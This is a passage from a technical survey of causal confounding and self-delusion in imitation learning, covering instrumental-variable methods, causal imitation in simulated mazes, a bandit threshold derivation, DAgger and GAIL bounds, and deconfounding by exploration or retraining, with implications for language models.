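A different kind of assumption comes from economics. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, illustrates it with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program trained on sales records might predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs also change prices, but they don't affect how many people want to fly. Price changes caused by fuel costs therefore show how price affects sales. Economists call a variable like fuel costs an instrument.

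Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, use the past as an instrumental variable. Their example is a pilot flying a quadcopter in persistent wind. The wind disturbs the recorded movements and also affects the positions in which the pilot makes the next ones.

A small made-up example shows the effect. Let s be the distance from the intended line, a the recorded movement and u a gust that lasts for two steps. The pilot always means to correct half of the distance:

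- sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁
- aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The gust uₜ₋₁ is part of aₜ, and it is also part of sₜ, because it disturbed the previous movement. If the gusts are independent with variance 1, a clone fitted by linear regression learns to correct only a quarter of the distance, however much data it has.

The previous position sₜ₋₁ helps predict sₜ, but it is independent of both gusts in aₜ. Dividing the average of aₜ · sₜ₋₁ by the average of sₜ · sₜ₋₁ gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, which is the coefficient in the pilot's actual rule.

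Swamy and colleagues extend this calculation to neural networks in two ways. The first method, DoubIL, needs a simulator:

1. Train an ordinary clone on the recordings.
2. Start the simulator from each recorded state and let the clone act for one step.
3. Pair the simulated new state with the action that the expert took next in the recording.
4. Train the final policy on these pairs, which no longer share a gust.

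The other method, ResiduIL, uses only the recordings. One network proposes actions, and a second tries to predict from the previous state how far those actions will be from the recorded ones. The first network is trained so that the second can't predict its errors. Both methods did better than cloning on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated running robots. On the robots, they nearly matched the expert when given enough data.

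The comparison with a clone is useful in itself because, in theory, the difference between the two policies in a given state equals the average hidden noise there. A developer can therefore treat a large difference as a sign of confounding. Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that nothing was confounded in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, but they suggest persistent noise as one cause of latching in real recordings.

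Because these methods assume that the noise is added to the expert's intended action, they work in cases that fail the back-door test. They also need an instrument from before the noise began. If a gust lasts for twenty steps instead of two, the instrument must be at least nineteen steps old instead of one, and the guarantee becomes weaker because such an old state may predict little about the present one.

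### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

The imitator should not copy the effects of the wind, because the pilot did not choose them. Slowing down for ice is different, because the driver's response to the hidden ice is what makes the driver worth copying. Shao's thesis covers both cases in one framework, in which the expert sees some of the hidden variables and the rest act as noise. The imitator should use the history to infer, as far as it can, the variables the expert sees, and remove the influence of the noise.

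Shao expresses this as a conditional moment restriction. In simplified notation, it is

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | older history] = 0

where aₜ is the expert's action and hₜ is the history on which the policy may depend. Whatever the older part of the history was, the policy's errors must average zero. ResiduIL aims at the same condition with a single state in place of the history.

Shao's algorithm, DML-IL, adapts a statistical technique called double machine learning. It first models how the recent history depends on the older part, then uses that model to fit the policy. Using different portions of the data for the two stages limits how much errors in the first stage affect the second. Shao proves how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, and reports that DML-IL outperforms earlier methods in simulated ticket pricing and on simulated robots.

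However, if the history includes past actions, self-delusion can return, because the policy may treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert saw.

### Mazes with a misleading compass

Until recently, researchers had tested the graph-based methods only on short or simple tasks. In July 2026, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim applied them to long ones in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. In the first set of tasks, an ant-like robot with eight joints has up to 1,000 steps to cross a maze. A hidden wind pushes the robot and deflects its compass. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only the compass. In the second set, a humanoid with 21 joints has up to 2,000 steps, with earth tremors in place of the wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

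Like the left-hand car on the motorway, the compass reflects both something the expert used and something that affects the outcome. The causal methods leave the compass out. Applying the sequential criterion to all 2,000 steps took more than four hours, and the list of inputs grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues therefore assume that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the graph has the same form throughout. They can then solve a short stretch in seconds and reuse the answer.

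Even with the right inputs, a clone's small errors accumulate until it drifts off course. Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the choice of inputs with two methods that let the imitator practise in the maze. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each demonstrated step and 0 for each of the imitator's own, then applies reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn learns a value function whose implied rewards favour the expert's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

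| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The last row is too noisy to rank the methods because it rests on only 100 runs per imitator. The striking ant results depend on a change in the wind between training and testing. Under the training wind, imitators with and without the compass earned similar rewards. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of danger from an input whose meaning changes than of harm from a missing input. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass error to 15% of its full strength, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn succeeded in about 80% of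 runs in the medium ant maze, compared with 87% and 83% for the causal versions. At half strength, the ordinary versions failed every time.

The strongest results also relied on more than fixed demonstrations, since Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn practised for up to two million steps. Causal cloning, the only causal method that used the recordings alone, fell well behind the expert in the large ant maze and the medium humanoid maze. The theory does not guarantee a perfect match here, because the imitators still lack the expert's view of the robot's heading. They do well because position, joint angles and speeds provide enough information to navigate.

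A smaller example from the same work isolates the effect of the compass. At a junction, an exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, while a sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time. The wind blows a quarter of the time in the recordings, so both routes are equally likely to succeed, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The compass shows the direction the expert is facing correctly in calm weather but wrongly in wind. A clone that follows the compass succeeds 69% of the time under the recorded conditions, compared with 75% for the expert.

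If the wind blows three quarters of the time, the compass follower's success rate drops to 40%, while the expert and a clone that ignores the compass both achieve 58%. Tagor and colleagues prove that no reweighting of the recorded situations would help, because following the compass best predicts the expert's action for every possible reading.

### Who draws the graph for web text?

All these methods need knowledge that the recordings do not contain. Kumor and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must supply the causal graph, and they regard this as unavoidable when variables are hidden. An engineer can list a robot's sensors and work out which ones the wind affects. Nobody has such a graph for web text, where the hidden variables include what the writers knew and wanted, and where the graph for a recipe would have different arrows from the graph for a quarrel.

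Bareinboim and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning implicitly assumes a causal model. Likewise, a developer who trains a model to imitate demonstrations using every available input implicitly assumes that those inputs leave out nothing important. This is a good reason to state such assumptions, but it doesn't show which causal graph is correct.

The most obvious causal graph for text would have arrows from the writer's hidden knowledge to every word, and from the facts behind that knowledge to whether the text is correct. Unless the earlier words reveal everything relevant, they cannot block the path from the next word through the writer's knowledge to the facts, so the back-door test fails. This agrees with Ortega and colleagues' argument that recordings of experts are not enough in general.

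An instrument would be no easier to find. Older text could serve as one only if it were independent of the hidden cause, but what a writer knows can shape a text from its first word. The bridge example has the same problem if the ice lasts all morning. The assumption of added noise also makes little sense for words. Some methods need no graph because they infer the hidden context through exploration, but they require the imitator to act. Causal repair looks more feasible for the logs of software agents, because a developer may at least know what each agent could see.

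### Is self-delusion a form of confounding?

Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to confounding in observational data, while Douglas and colleagues treat it as the same problem that Zhang and colleagues studied. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns the mistake and the second concerns its source.

Confounding in observational data makes it hard to estimate an effect from records of other people's choices. Self-delusion is an error in updating on one's own choice, and it can happen without any records. Ortega and Braun's controller, for example, combined specialists whose behaviour the designer knew exactly, yet it still went wrong when it treated its own outputs as evidence. Douglas and colleagues ask why a model trained on recordings makes this error and trace it to hidden context like the missing tail light.

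Both problems occur in the two-box game. The expert always finds the prize, while an imitator that doesn't know the arrangement finds it half the time, whatever policy it follows. The back-door criterion detects this shortfall, which would exist even if the imitator made no forecasts. Self-delusion is the additional mistake of expecting a prize in whichever box it has opened. Treating the choice as an intervention corrects the forecast to 1/2, but the imitator still loses half its games.

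Correcting the forecast becomes valuable when the imitator can try again. In the five-armed bandit, the imitator cannot match the expert's performance, because its first pulls are guesses and earn less than the expert's. But if it treats those pulls as interventions, it can learn from their results which arm is best.

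## Do more demonstrations cure the problem?

More demonstrations bring a model closer to the best predictor of the demonstrators' next action. When the record omits something the demonstrators knew, that predictor is the conditional policy, which conditions on its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. Whether more demonstrations help therefore depends on how well the conditional policy performs once it acts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this on the five-armed bandit of Ortega and colleagues.

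### Two thousand pulls

In Swamy and colleagues' version, the player sees a plus after pulling the right arm and a minus after pulling a wrong one, but a fixed share of these signals is false. They varied that share and the expert's error rate, and at each setting ran the conditional and interventional policies for 2,000 steps, in 100 trials. They computed both policies from exact formulas instead of training networks, so the results show what unlimited demonstrations and a perfect fit would achieve.

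The interventional policy matched the expert except where exactly half the signals were false. Such signals carry no information, so the problem is not identifiable and no method could find the right arm. The conditional policy matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, and a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. When it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 rounds of feedback it was right in only about one episode in five.

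### Where the trap begins

Swamy and colleagues mapped this boundary by simulation. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, derives it from the model's equations. Let p be the expert's chance of pulling the right arm, q its chance of pulling each wrong arm (with p greater than q), and e the chance that a signal is false (below 1/2). Suppose the imitator has come to believe in a wrong arm and pulls as an expert with that belief would. Two things change the log odds of the believed arm against the right one:

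- The pull itself. The imitator pulls the believed arm with probability p, which adds ln(p/q), and the right arm with probability q, which subtracts the same amount. The average is (p − q) ln(p/q).
- The signal. It matters only after a pull of one of these two arms, which happens with probability p + q. A true signal subtracts ln((1 − e)/e) and a false one adds it. The average is −(p + q)(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e).

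Together they give

average change per step = (p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)

Dividing by p + q gives both terms the form (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x), with x = q/(p + q) in the first and x = e in the second. This function falls as x rises from 0 to 1/2. The error therefore sustains itself exactly when

e > q/(p + q)

The right-hand side is the expert's error rate in choosing between the correct arm and one particular wrong arm. A wrong belief reinforces itself when the signals are less reliable than an expert's pulls would be.

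In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and e = 0.25. The threshold is 1/7, or about 14%, and the average change is 0.90 − 0.38 = +0.51. The odds for the wrong arm typically grow by two thirds at each step, reaching around 10²² to 1 after 100 steps. The interventional policy drops the first term, so the average change is −0.38 and the odds shrink by almost a third per step.

Because these are averages, a run above the threshold can still escape a wrong belief by luck, especially if it is only slightly above. Below the threshold, every wrong belief eventually collapses. A belief in the right arm reinforces itself on either side of the threshold, which explains how one of the three conditional runs that Ortega and colleagues published could succeed.

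### Better experts, worse imitators

The formula implies that a more reliable expert makes the trap worse. In the table, the expert still chooses among five arms, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones.

| Expert pulls the right arm | Threshold for false signals | Change per step at 25% false signals, conditional | The same, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | −0.06 | −0.30 |
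| 60% | 14% | +0.51 | −0.38 |
| 80% | 5.9% | +1.61 | −0.47 |
| 95% | 1.3% | +3.53 | −0.53 |
| 99% | 0.25% | +5.36 | −0.55 |

A skilled expert's pulls are strong evidence, so an imitator that mistakes its own pulls for an expert's needs very clean feedback to recover. Keeping only the best demonstrators' recordings may therefore make recovery harder, even though it improves the data. Adding arms also makes recovery harder, because the expert makes each particular mistake less often. With 100 wrong arms instead of four, and an expert still right 60% of the time, the threshold for feedback noise falls from 14% to 0.7%. The interventional policy, by contrast, corrects itself slightly faster when the expert is better.

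In the simulated diagram, too, the conditional policy tolerates a wider range of false signals as the expert makes more mistakes. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since an expert who makes more mistakes visits more of the histories that a mistaken imitator creates. The simulated boundary may not match the formula exactly, because their program also replaced some of the imitator's pulls with random ones, at the expert's error rate. If these random pulls came on top of the mistakes the imitator copies, they would raise the threshold for a 60% expert from 14% to about 20%. The appendix gives the pass mark as the expert's error rate minus 0.12, which seems to be a misprint for the success rate minus 0.12.

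Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) give a second diagram in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They found that the conditional policy matches the expert only if the randomness in the expert's behaviour outweighs the randomness in the environment, which is the threshold condition in words.

The best-informed expert can be the wrong one to copy even when no context is hidden from the imitator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid most of a maze from people demonstrating a video game, and the shape of the hole from people steering a robot that inserts pegs. The recordings kept the full view, so the imitators saw more than the demonstrators did. Clones of these blindfolded demonstrators did better on unseen mazes and pegs than clones of fully informed ones. The benefit came from the demonstrators' searching, which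 carries over to a new maze better than a known route does. In their theory, the shortfall on new tasks includes a term proportional to √(I/m), where I measures how much information about the task reaches the demonstrator and m is the number of demonstrated tasks, so halving I shrinks that term as much as doubling m.

### The average gap in the long run

An imitator that lacks the expert's knowledge will make mistakes at first, so Swamy and colleagues ask whether its average performance eventually catches up. They define the average imitation gap over T steps as

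AIG(T) = (expert's expected total reward − imitator's expected total reward) / T

The gap between the imitator and the expert can shrink to zero if, with a long enough history, some policy available to the imitator can act as the expert would. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) calls this property of the problem asymptotic realizability and gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. The car cannot know at first that it should stop, but after a few moments it can infer this from the other cars slowing down. This works because the sign stays where it is and keeps affecting what the car observes.

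Their main theorem bounds the long-run gap for three kinds of training:

- DAgger and similar methods, in which the expert labels the imitator's own histories: AIG ≤ H · ε_on(∞)
- methods such as GAIL, which compare whole runs of the imitator with the expert's: AIG ≤ ε_rew(∞)
- cloning: AIG ≤ Σₜ [ε_off(t) + δ_off(t)]

Each ε is an error in matching the expert, measured by the test that shows the largest difference. For the first two kinds, ε is the error that remains late in the episode. H is the largest loss an expert can incur in recovering from a single mistake. For cloning, ε_off is measured on the expert's histories, and δ_off is the error from using the visible history in place of the hidden context.

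Cloning is the only one of the three whose bound adds up the errors of every step, including the unavoidable early ones. Suppose the error at step t is 1/t and H is 1. Over 1,000 steps the errors average 0.0075, which is the bound for DAgger. Their sum is 7.5, which is the bound for cloning. This bound is uninformative because rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 anyway.

Swamy and colleagues add an example in which cloning fails, since a weak upper bound does not prove that it does. A learner walks along a cliff and falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), after which it earns nothing. Its chance of falling at each step shrinks towards zero, but its chance of surviving T steps is only 1/(T + 1). If each safe step earns 1 point, the learner earns an average of between six and seven points in 1,000 steps, and its average gap from the expert approaches 1 point per step.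 (The proof gives a gap that grows without limit, apparently because it adds up the losses from falls at every step, although the learner can fall only once.) The cliff example shows that early errors can ruin cloning even without hidden context. In the bandit example, hidden context makes early errors persist.

### Running at an unknown speed

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that must run at a target speed. The expert always knows this speed. On HalfCheetah, the imitator sees only whether it is running too fast or too slowly. On Ant, it gets no information about the target for the first 200 steps, then sees the speed itself.

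The researchers cloned the expert from 25 recordings, once with only the current state as input and once with the last five states and four actions. Adding the history lowered the clones' average reward on both robots, even though it could have helped the imitator work out the target speed. DAgger imitators showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time those with history predicted the expert's actions better than those without.

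These results alone cannot separate the effect of hidden context from the effect of too little data. The clones had 25 recordings, while DAgger gathered about 200 more runs with the expert's labels. On Ant, the target was also visible for most of the run, so early mistakes probably did part of the damage by leading the clones into unfamiliar states.

Vuorio and colleagues generated new demonstrations for every training update, so data was never scarce. On the bandit, their network trained on about half a million episodes. Its probabilities closely matched those of the exact conditional policy, both on the expert's recordings and in its own runs, where it did much worse than the expert. Unfamiliar histories cannot explain this failure, because the network still gave the right probabilities for what an expert with the same history would do. Clones trained on unlimited demonstrations also did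 much worse than otherwise identical imitators that were given the hidden context. This happened on a moon lander with unknown key bindings, a noisier version of the HalfCheetah task, and a task where Ant had to run to a spot whose exact position was given only to the expert.

### What scale can fix

Larger models and datasets do help when the record is complete but the model has learned it badly. Yue, Salia and colleagues (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings drawn from more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games. To measure how much a model relied on the screen, they replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes, left the action history unchanged, and recorded how much the predictions changed. Larger models and larger datasets made the predictions more sensitive to the screen, except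 when the dataset was very small.

This supports Spencer and colleagues' view that copying comes from a shortage of data and capacity. But the model saw much the same screen as the players, and in a toy version with an obstacle and a brake light, it saw everything relevant. The measure also shows only that the screen matters more, so the model may still treat its own actions as evidence. If past actions reveal something hidden about an expert, a better predictor should use them more.

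Yue and colleagues estimate that the loss of their largest model would level off at 1.111 no matter how much data they added. By their formula, doubling the dataset removes about 15% of the loss above that floor. The floor includes loss caused by arbitrary choices and by information that the players had but the recordings left out.

A theorem about text generation seems at first to contradict the bandit. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from the known result that, if one of the candidate models fits the demonstrators exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

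D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over sequences and the demonstrators' (zero if the two are identical), N is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula does not include sequence length, so with enough data the model's distribution is close to the demonstrators' even for long texts. On any score from 0 to 1, the model's average is at most D below the demonstrators'.

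The guarantee covers scores that depend only on the prompt and the generated text. A model can learn to write a convincing account of opening a box and finding a prize, because such accounts have a distribution that it can reproduce. But whether the box it names really holds the prize depends on a fact outside the text. The expert's choice of box is correlated with the prize's location in the recordings, but the model's choice is not, even if D is zero.

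If no candidate model fits exactly, sequence length matters again. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can then produce a squared distance that grows in proportion to the length, even when a much better model is among the candidates. One reason they list for a poor fit is hidden context, which they call privileged information. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results from experiments in which simulated robots imitated experts who saw the full state. The imitators' shortfall per step increased as the runs grew from 50 to 450 steps. Earlier work on similar tasks had found little such growth when the imitator could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues conclude that the poor fit matters more here than the number of samples.

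### When observations give the answer away

Informative outcomes make conditioning less harmful, and the formula for the bandit shows how much information is enough. If each pull produced several independent signals instead of one, the feedback term would grow in proportion. At the settings Ortega and colleagues use, the average change is still +0.13 with two signals per pull but falls to −0.26 with three, so the trap disappears without extra demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions where the hidden context always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what the imitator can observe. For example, a driver may slow down long before an icy bridge, although the road shows no sign of ice until the car is on it.

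Even having an expert label the imitator's own attempts may not help if the observations reveal nothing about what the expert knows. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a language model that writes random bits and a checker that accepts only strings whose bits are all the same. For each string, a teacher knows the last bit in advance and recommends it at every position. When the teacher writes the string itself, it always passes. But the bits the model has written so far give no hint of the last one, so the model sees 0 and 1 recommended equally often. It learns nothing, and with ten bits it passes once in 512 tries. Ordinary recordings of the teacher would work here, because a model trained to copy them would choose the first bit at random, repeat it, and always pass.

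How quickly the hidden state changes also matters. Song and colleagues analyse a setting where each observation correctly identifies the state except with a small probability δ. If the state evolves predictably, evidence accumulates across observations and uncertainty soon fades. An imitator that uses its whole history correctly then has a total loss of order δ, however long the run. Cloning will not learn exactly this policy, because it latches, but Song and colleagues think it may do equally well here.

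If the state is redrawn at random at every step, past observations don't help identify the current state, and errors accumulate. Suppose each state has a different correct action and 1% of observations are misleading (δ = 1%). An imitator that is fooled by every misleading observation then has a 63% chance of taking at least one wrong action in 100 steps, and a longer history does not reduce that chance.

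## Must the learner act for itself?

When the recordings omit something the demonstrators knew, collecting more of the same kind won't stop an imitator from treating its own actions as evidence of what they knew. Having an expert label the imitator's own attempts can stop this, as the guarantees for DAgger show, but experts are expensive and often unavailable. Other methods require less from the expert but depend on other conditions.

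| Cure | What the expert provides | Must the learner act during training? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, counterfactual teaching | Answers about the learner's own histories | Yes | The expert's actions stay out of those histories |
| GAIL | Recordings | Yes, in many runs | Reinforcement learning must work reliably |
| Exploring to infer the hidden context | Recordings | Yes | Outcomes must reveal the context |
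| Retraining on one's own attempts | Recordings, for the first training | Yes | A success signal, if choices are to improve |
| Recordings alone | Endless recordings | No | The expert keeps trying everything |
| Recordings of people who learn as they go | Recordings | No | The record omits nothing they knew |
| Labels with the best action | The best action in each training task | No | Whoever acted in the histories did not know it |

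### Exploring without an expert

Vuorio and colleagues combine two kinds of data. Recordings show what an expert does in each hidden context, but not which context it was. The imitator's own runs contain no expert actions, but they do show how the world responds in each context. The algorithm learns from these runs to recognise the context, and from the recordings what to do in it:

1. An episode starts with a randomly drawn hidden context, and the imitator acts without seeing it.
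2. An inference network reads the episode step by step and summarises what it suggests about the context in a list of numbers, z. A second network predicts each next state from the current state, the action and z. The program trains both networks together.
3. The inference network reads the expert's stored recordings and attaches a z to each.
4. A policy network learns to predict the expert's actions from the current state and the attached z.
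5. The cycle starts again, with the improved policy doing the exploring.

In use, the imitator updates z after every step and acts as an expert would in the context that z suggests. It needs no rewards and no expert queries. In simplified form, the quantity that training maximises in step 2 is

log p(next state | state, action, z) − β · KL(new belief about z ‖ previous belief about z)

where β sets how strongly the program discourages changes of belief. The probability of the action is missing. In the imitator's own runs it doesn't depend on the context, so it drops out, just as P(a | θ) does under the interventional rule.

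In the five-armed bandit, the payouts in a recording of 100 expert pulls typically favour the best arm over any other single arm by more than a trillion to one. The label therefore almost always identifies the best arm, and the policy learns to pull the labelled arm 60% of the time.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that the label has to come from late in the recording. Suppose the program instead labelled each step with the belief based on the payouts so far. After one failed pull of arm 3, the label would give that arm an 8% chance of being the best. In the recordings, this label occurs only where an expert has just pulled arm 3, and such experts pull it again 27% of the time, whereas the imitator should do so 14% of the time. A flexible policy network trained on these labels would therefore learn the conditional policy again. The basic algorithm avoids this by using the label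 from the end of the recording. However, Vuorio and colleagues found that labels from the current step worked better on their harder tasks, so some confounding may remain there.

### Results with unreliable feedback

On the bandit, the trained imitator's choices closely matched the exact interventional policy's, both on the expert's recordings and when it played for itself, but it needed more training than plain cloning. The expert mixes its choices, and GAIL never reached that behaviour there because a policy that always makes the same choice can maximise the reward GAIL learns.

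Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on the moon lander, the runner and the ant-like robot from their cloning experiments, all with unreliable feedback. For example, 15% of the lander's actions were random, as were 20% of the signals indicating whether the runner was too fast or too slow. Their method clearly beat cloning on all three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. They suspect the ant is the hardest case because it may set off in the wrong direction, and expert labels help it recover. GAIL beat cloning only on the lander, even though it collected four times as many episodes between updates.

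Without the noise, plain cloning did as well as DAgger on the running task, which contradicts the earlier result of Swamy and colleagues. Vuorio and colleagues suspect that the earlier clones had too few recordings. Their experiments show that exploration works where self-delusion is severe, but give little evidence about how often it is severe. They also acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem DAgger was designed for, because even given the context, the imitator has no demonstrations to copy in situations the expert never visits.

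### When recordings alone are enough

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that an imitator can in principle learn the interventional policy without acting at all during training. For each recording i, a program counts how often each action followed each state, which gives an estimate π̂ᵢ of that expert's policy. It also counts how often each next state followed each state and action, which gives an estimate p̂ᵢ of how the world responded. Once the imitator acts, it weighs the recordings by how well they explain the responses it has met:

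- weight of recording i ∝ Πₜ p̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
- next action = drawn from the weighted average of π̂ᵢ(a | s) over all recordings

By the theorem, this is exactly the interventional policy if there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length in which the hidden context never changes and the expert takes every action in every state infinitely often.

In the bandit, arm 3 would pay out 75% of the time in recordings from machines where it is the best arm. After a failed pull of arm 3, these recordings get a weight of 0.25 and all others get 0.75. This gives the same 8% as before. The weights don't depend on how often the expert chose arm 3.

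This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, because their two-box game violates the theorem's assumptions. The expert never opens the wrong box, so no recording shows what would happen if someone did.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the expert try everything. An expert who pulls each wrong arm 10% of the time tries each one about ten times in 100 pulls, but an expert who is right 99% of the time pulls any given wrong arm only once in 400. So the imitator's task is again harder when the expert is better. On the bridge, a single recording would have to show the same driver crossing the same ice many times, sometimes slowly and sometimes at full speed. The requirement is even harder to meet in text, because the state never recurs if it includes everything written so far.

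Hidden context also doesn't usually stay fixed. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a car that drives over many stretches of road, each with its own hidden conditions. Counts from a recording that spans several contexts would mix them together.

Imitation also runs into trouble when the hidden variable changes what the demonstrator does but not how the world responds. Take the agents who always go left or always go right. The world responds to a step to the left in the same way in every recording, so all recordings keep equal weights and the imitator goes on mixing left and right. The theorem still holds, but the interventional policy it recovers is the wrong one to use in this case. In other cases, no method can succeed. For example, if a courier knows which of two identical doors is the right one, and nothing visible happens after the delivery, an imitator can never learn which door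 to choose.

Vuorio and colleagues also describe a practical algorithm that needs only recordings, assuming that the way the world responds fully determines how the expert behaves. It fits a model of the world to the recordings, lets an uninformed policy act inside that model, and trains the inference network on the resulting episodes. The learner therefore still acts, but only inside the model, which may be wrong about actions the expert never took. Their experiments tested the version that explores the real environment.

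### A padlock with five unknown switches

Retraining a model on its own attempts requires neither an expert nor an inference network. Douglas and colleagues show why it corrects the forecasts. Let o be what the expert saw, a the action and s the result. A model trained on the expert's records learns the first of these forecasts, and a model retrained on its own actions learns the second:

- from the expert's records: Σ_o P(s | a, o) · P(o) · P(a | o) / P(a)
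- from its own actions: Σ_o P(s | a, o) · P(o)

On the bridge, the predicted chance of a skid after slowing down would fall from 6.9% to the correct 2%. Nobody has to record the ice, but each trial must have fresh ice conditions that are independent of the imitator's choice. The new data must also replace the old. If the developer pooled equal numbers of slowing cases from the old and new data without marking which was which, the prediction would be about 4.5%.

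To test this, Douglas and colleagues built a padlock game with 15 switches, in which the lock opens when all the switches match a code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that were wrong, so they always succeeded within 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping.

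They then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and retrained it on these games. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's forecast that the lock will open and the correct forecast. A model that assigned success a probability of 1 when the true chance was one in four would score ln 4, or 1.386.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
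|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the false confidence. It did not give the model the missing digits, and it hardly changed how often the lock opened. The percentages are consistent with 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

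A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others once tries six of the 32 possible combinations, and so opens the lock in 18.75% of games. Both models had success rates just below that, which suggests that they played in roughly this way. A player who kept flipping could try all 32 combinations in 31 moves. After retraining, the model predicted much better whether the lock would open, but apparently it seldom used this to keep trying.

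Better forecasts need not lead to better choices, because the actions in the retraining data are the model's own. A model that learns to predict them perfectly will choose exactly as it did before. For example, a bandit player that fixates on arm 3 would forecast the payouts correctly after such retraining but still pull arm 3. Counterfactual teaching avoids this because the training target is the expert's action. Douglas and colleagues instead ask the retrained model for a success. This can improve play over many rounds, as it does in their card game, but only by selecting among actions the model already tries.

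The bottom row of the table shows what the demonstrations contributed. Its success rate of 0.05% is about the chance of finding the code by trying 16 of the 32,768 possibilities, so random play had taught the model nothing about the ten fixed digits. Douglas and colleagues conclude that it is efficient to learn a task's structure from demonstrations first and remove the delusion afterwards.

### Demonstrators who find out on the record

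The fixes so far assume that the expert knew something from the start that the record omits. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied experts who start without such knowledge in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. In their main experiment, five variables influence one another in a pattern that changes every episode. The expert first sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. It is then told which variable to maximise, uses its results to work out which one to change, and changes it.

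An imitator trained only on recordings of this expert learned to do the same. In the recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was on the main route for influencing E, and the imitator still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simple rules did, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, five of which mattered in any episode, it also learned to experiment on the relevant ones when it met combinations absent from the recordings.

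Self-delusion does not arise here because the expert's experiments follow a fixed routine and its later choice depends only on recorded results. P(a | θ, history) is therefore the same for every θ, so multiplying by it does not change the posterior over θ, and the conditional and interventional policies are the same. This is also true of algorithm distillation, in which a transformer learns from the complete training histories of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Transformers as Decision Makers* treats this as the special case in which the recorded algorithm uses only the visible history.

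Lampinen and colleagues present their work as a complement to Ortega and colleagues' work. They expect models trained actively to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good. The imitator must also be able to experiment once it is in use, since watching the variables was not enough.

Explanations also helped. In one task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Imitators that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape. The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla could work out from four worked examples that a third feature mattered, even though the examples covered only the other two. It could do this only when the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

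Explanations can record hidden context. If the commuters had said "the radio warns of ice", footage with sound would contain the missing fact. But an imitator that produces this sentence without a radio has only made another guess, which it may then treat as evidence. In the experiments with objects, the explanations described the result of a test that had just taken place, so a model that wrote its own could base them on that result. Some web text, such as a log of someone hunting for a bug, shows how its author found something out, but an encyclopedia article usually does not.

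A demonstrator whose learning is visible in the record may still be a poor one to copy, and you can't tell from the training loss. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models on the dialogues of several teachers who asked questions to identify a hidden circuit. The students trained on Llama-3.1-70B's dialogues had the lowest validation loss because its questions were the easiest to predict, even though it guessed the circuit correctly in only 0.2% of episodes.

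### Informed answers to uninformed histories

A learner can also learn from an expert who knows the answer from the start, provided that the expert's actions stay out of the history. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from a history of actions and rewards, and the loss does not include predictions of the actions in the history.

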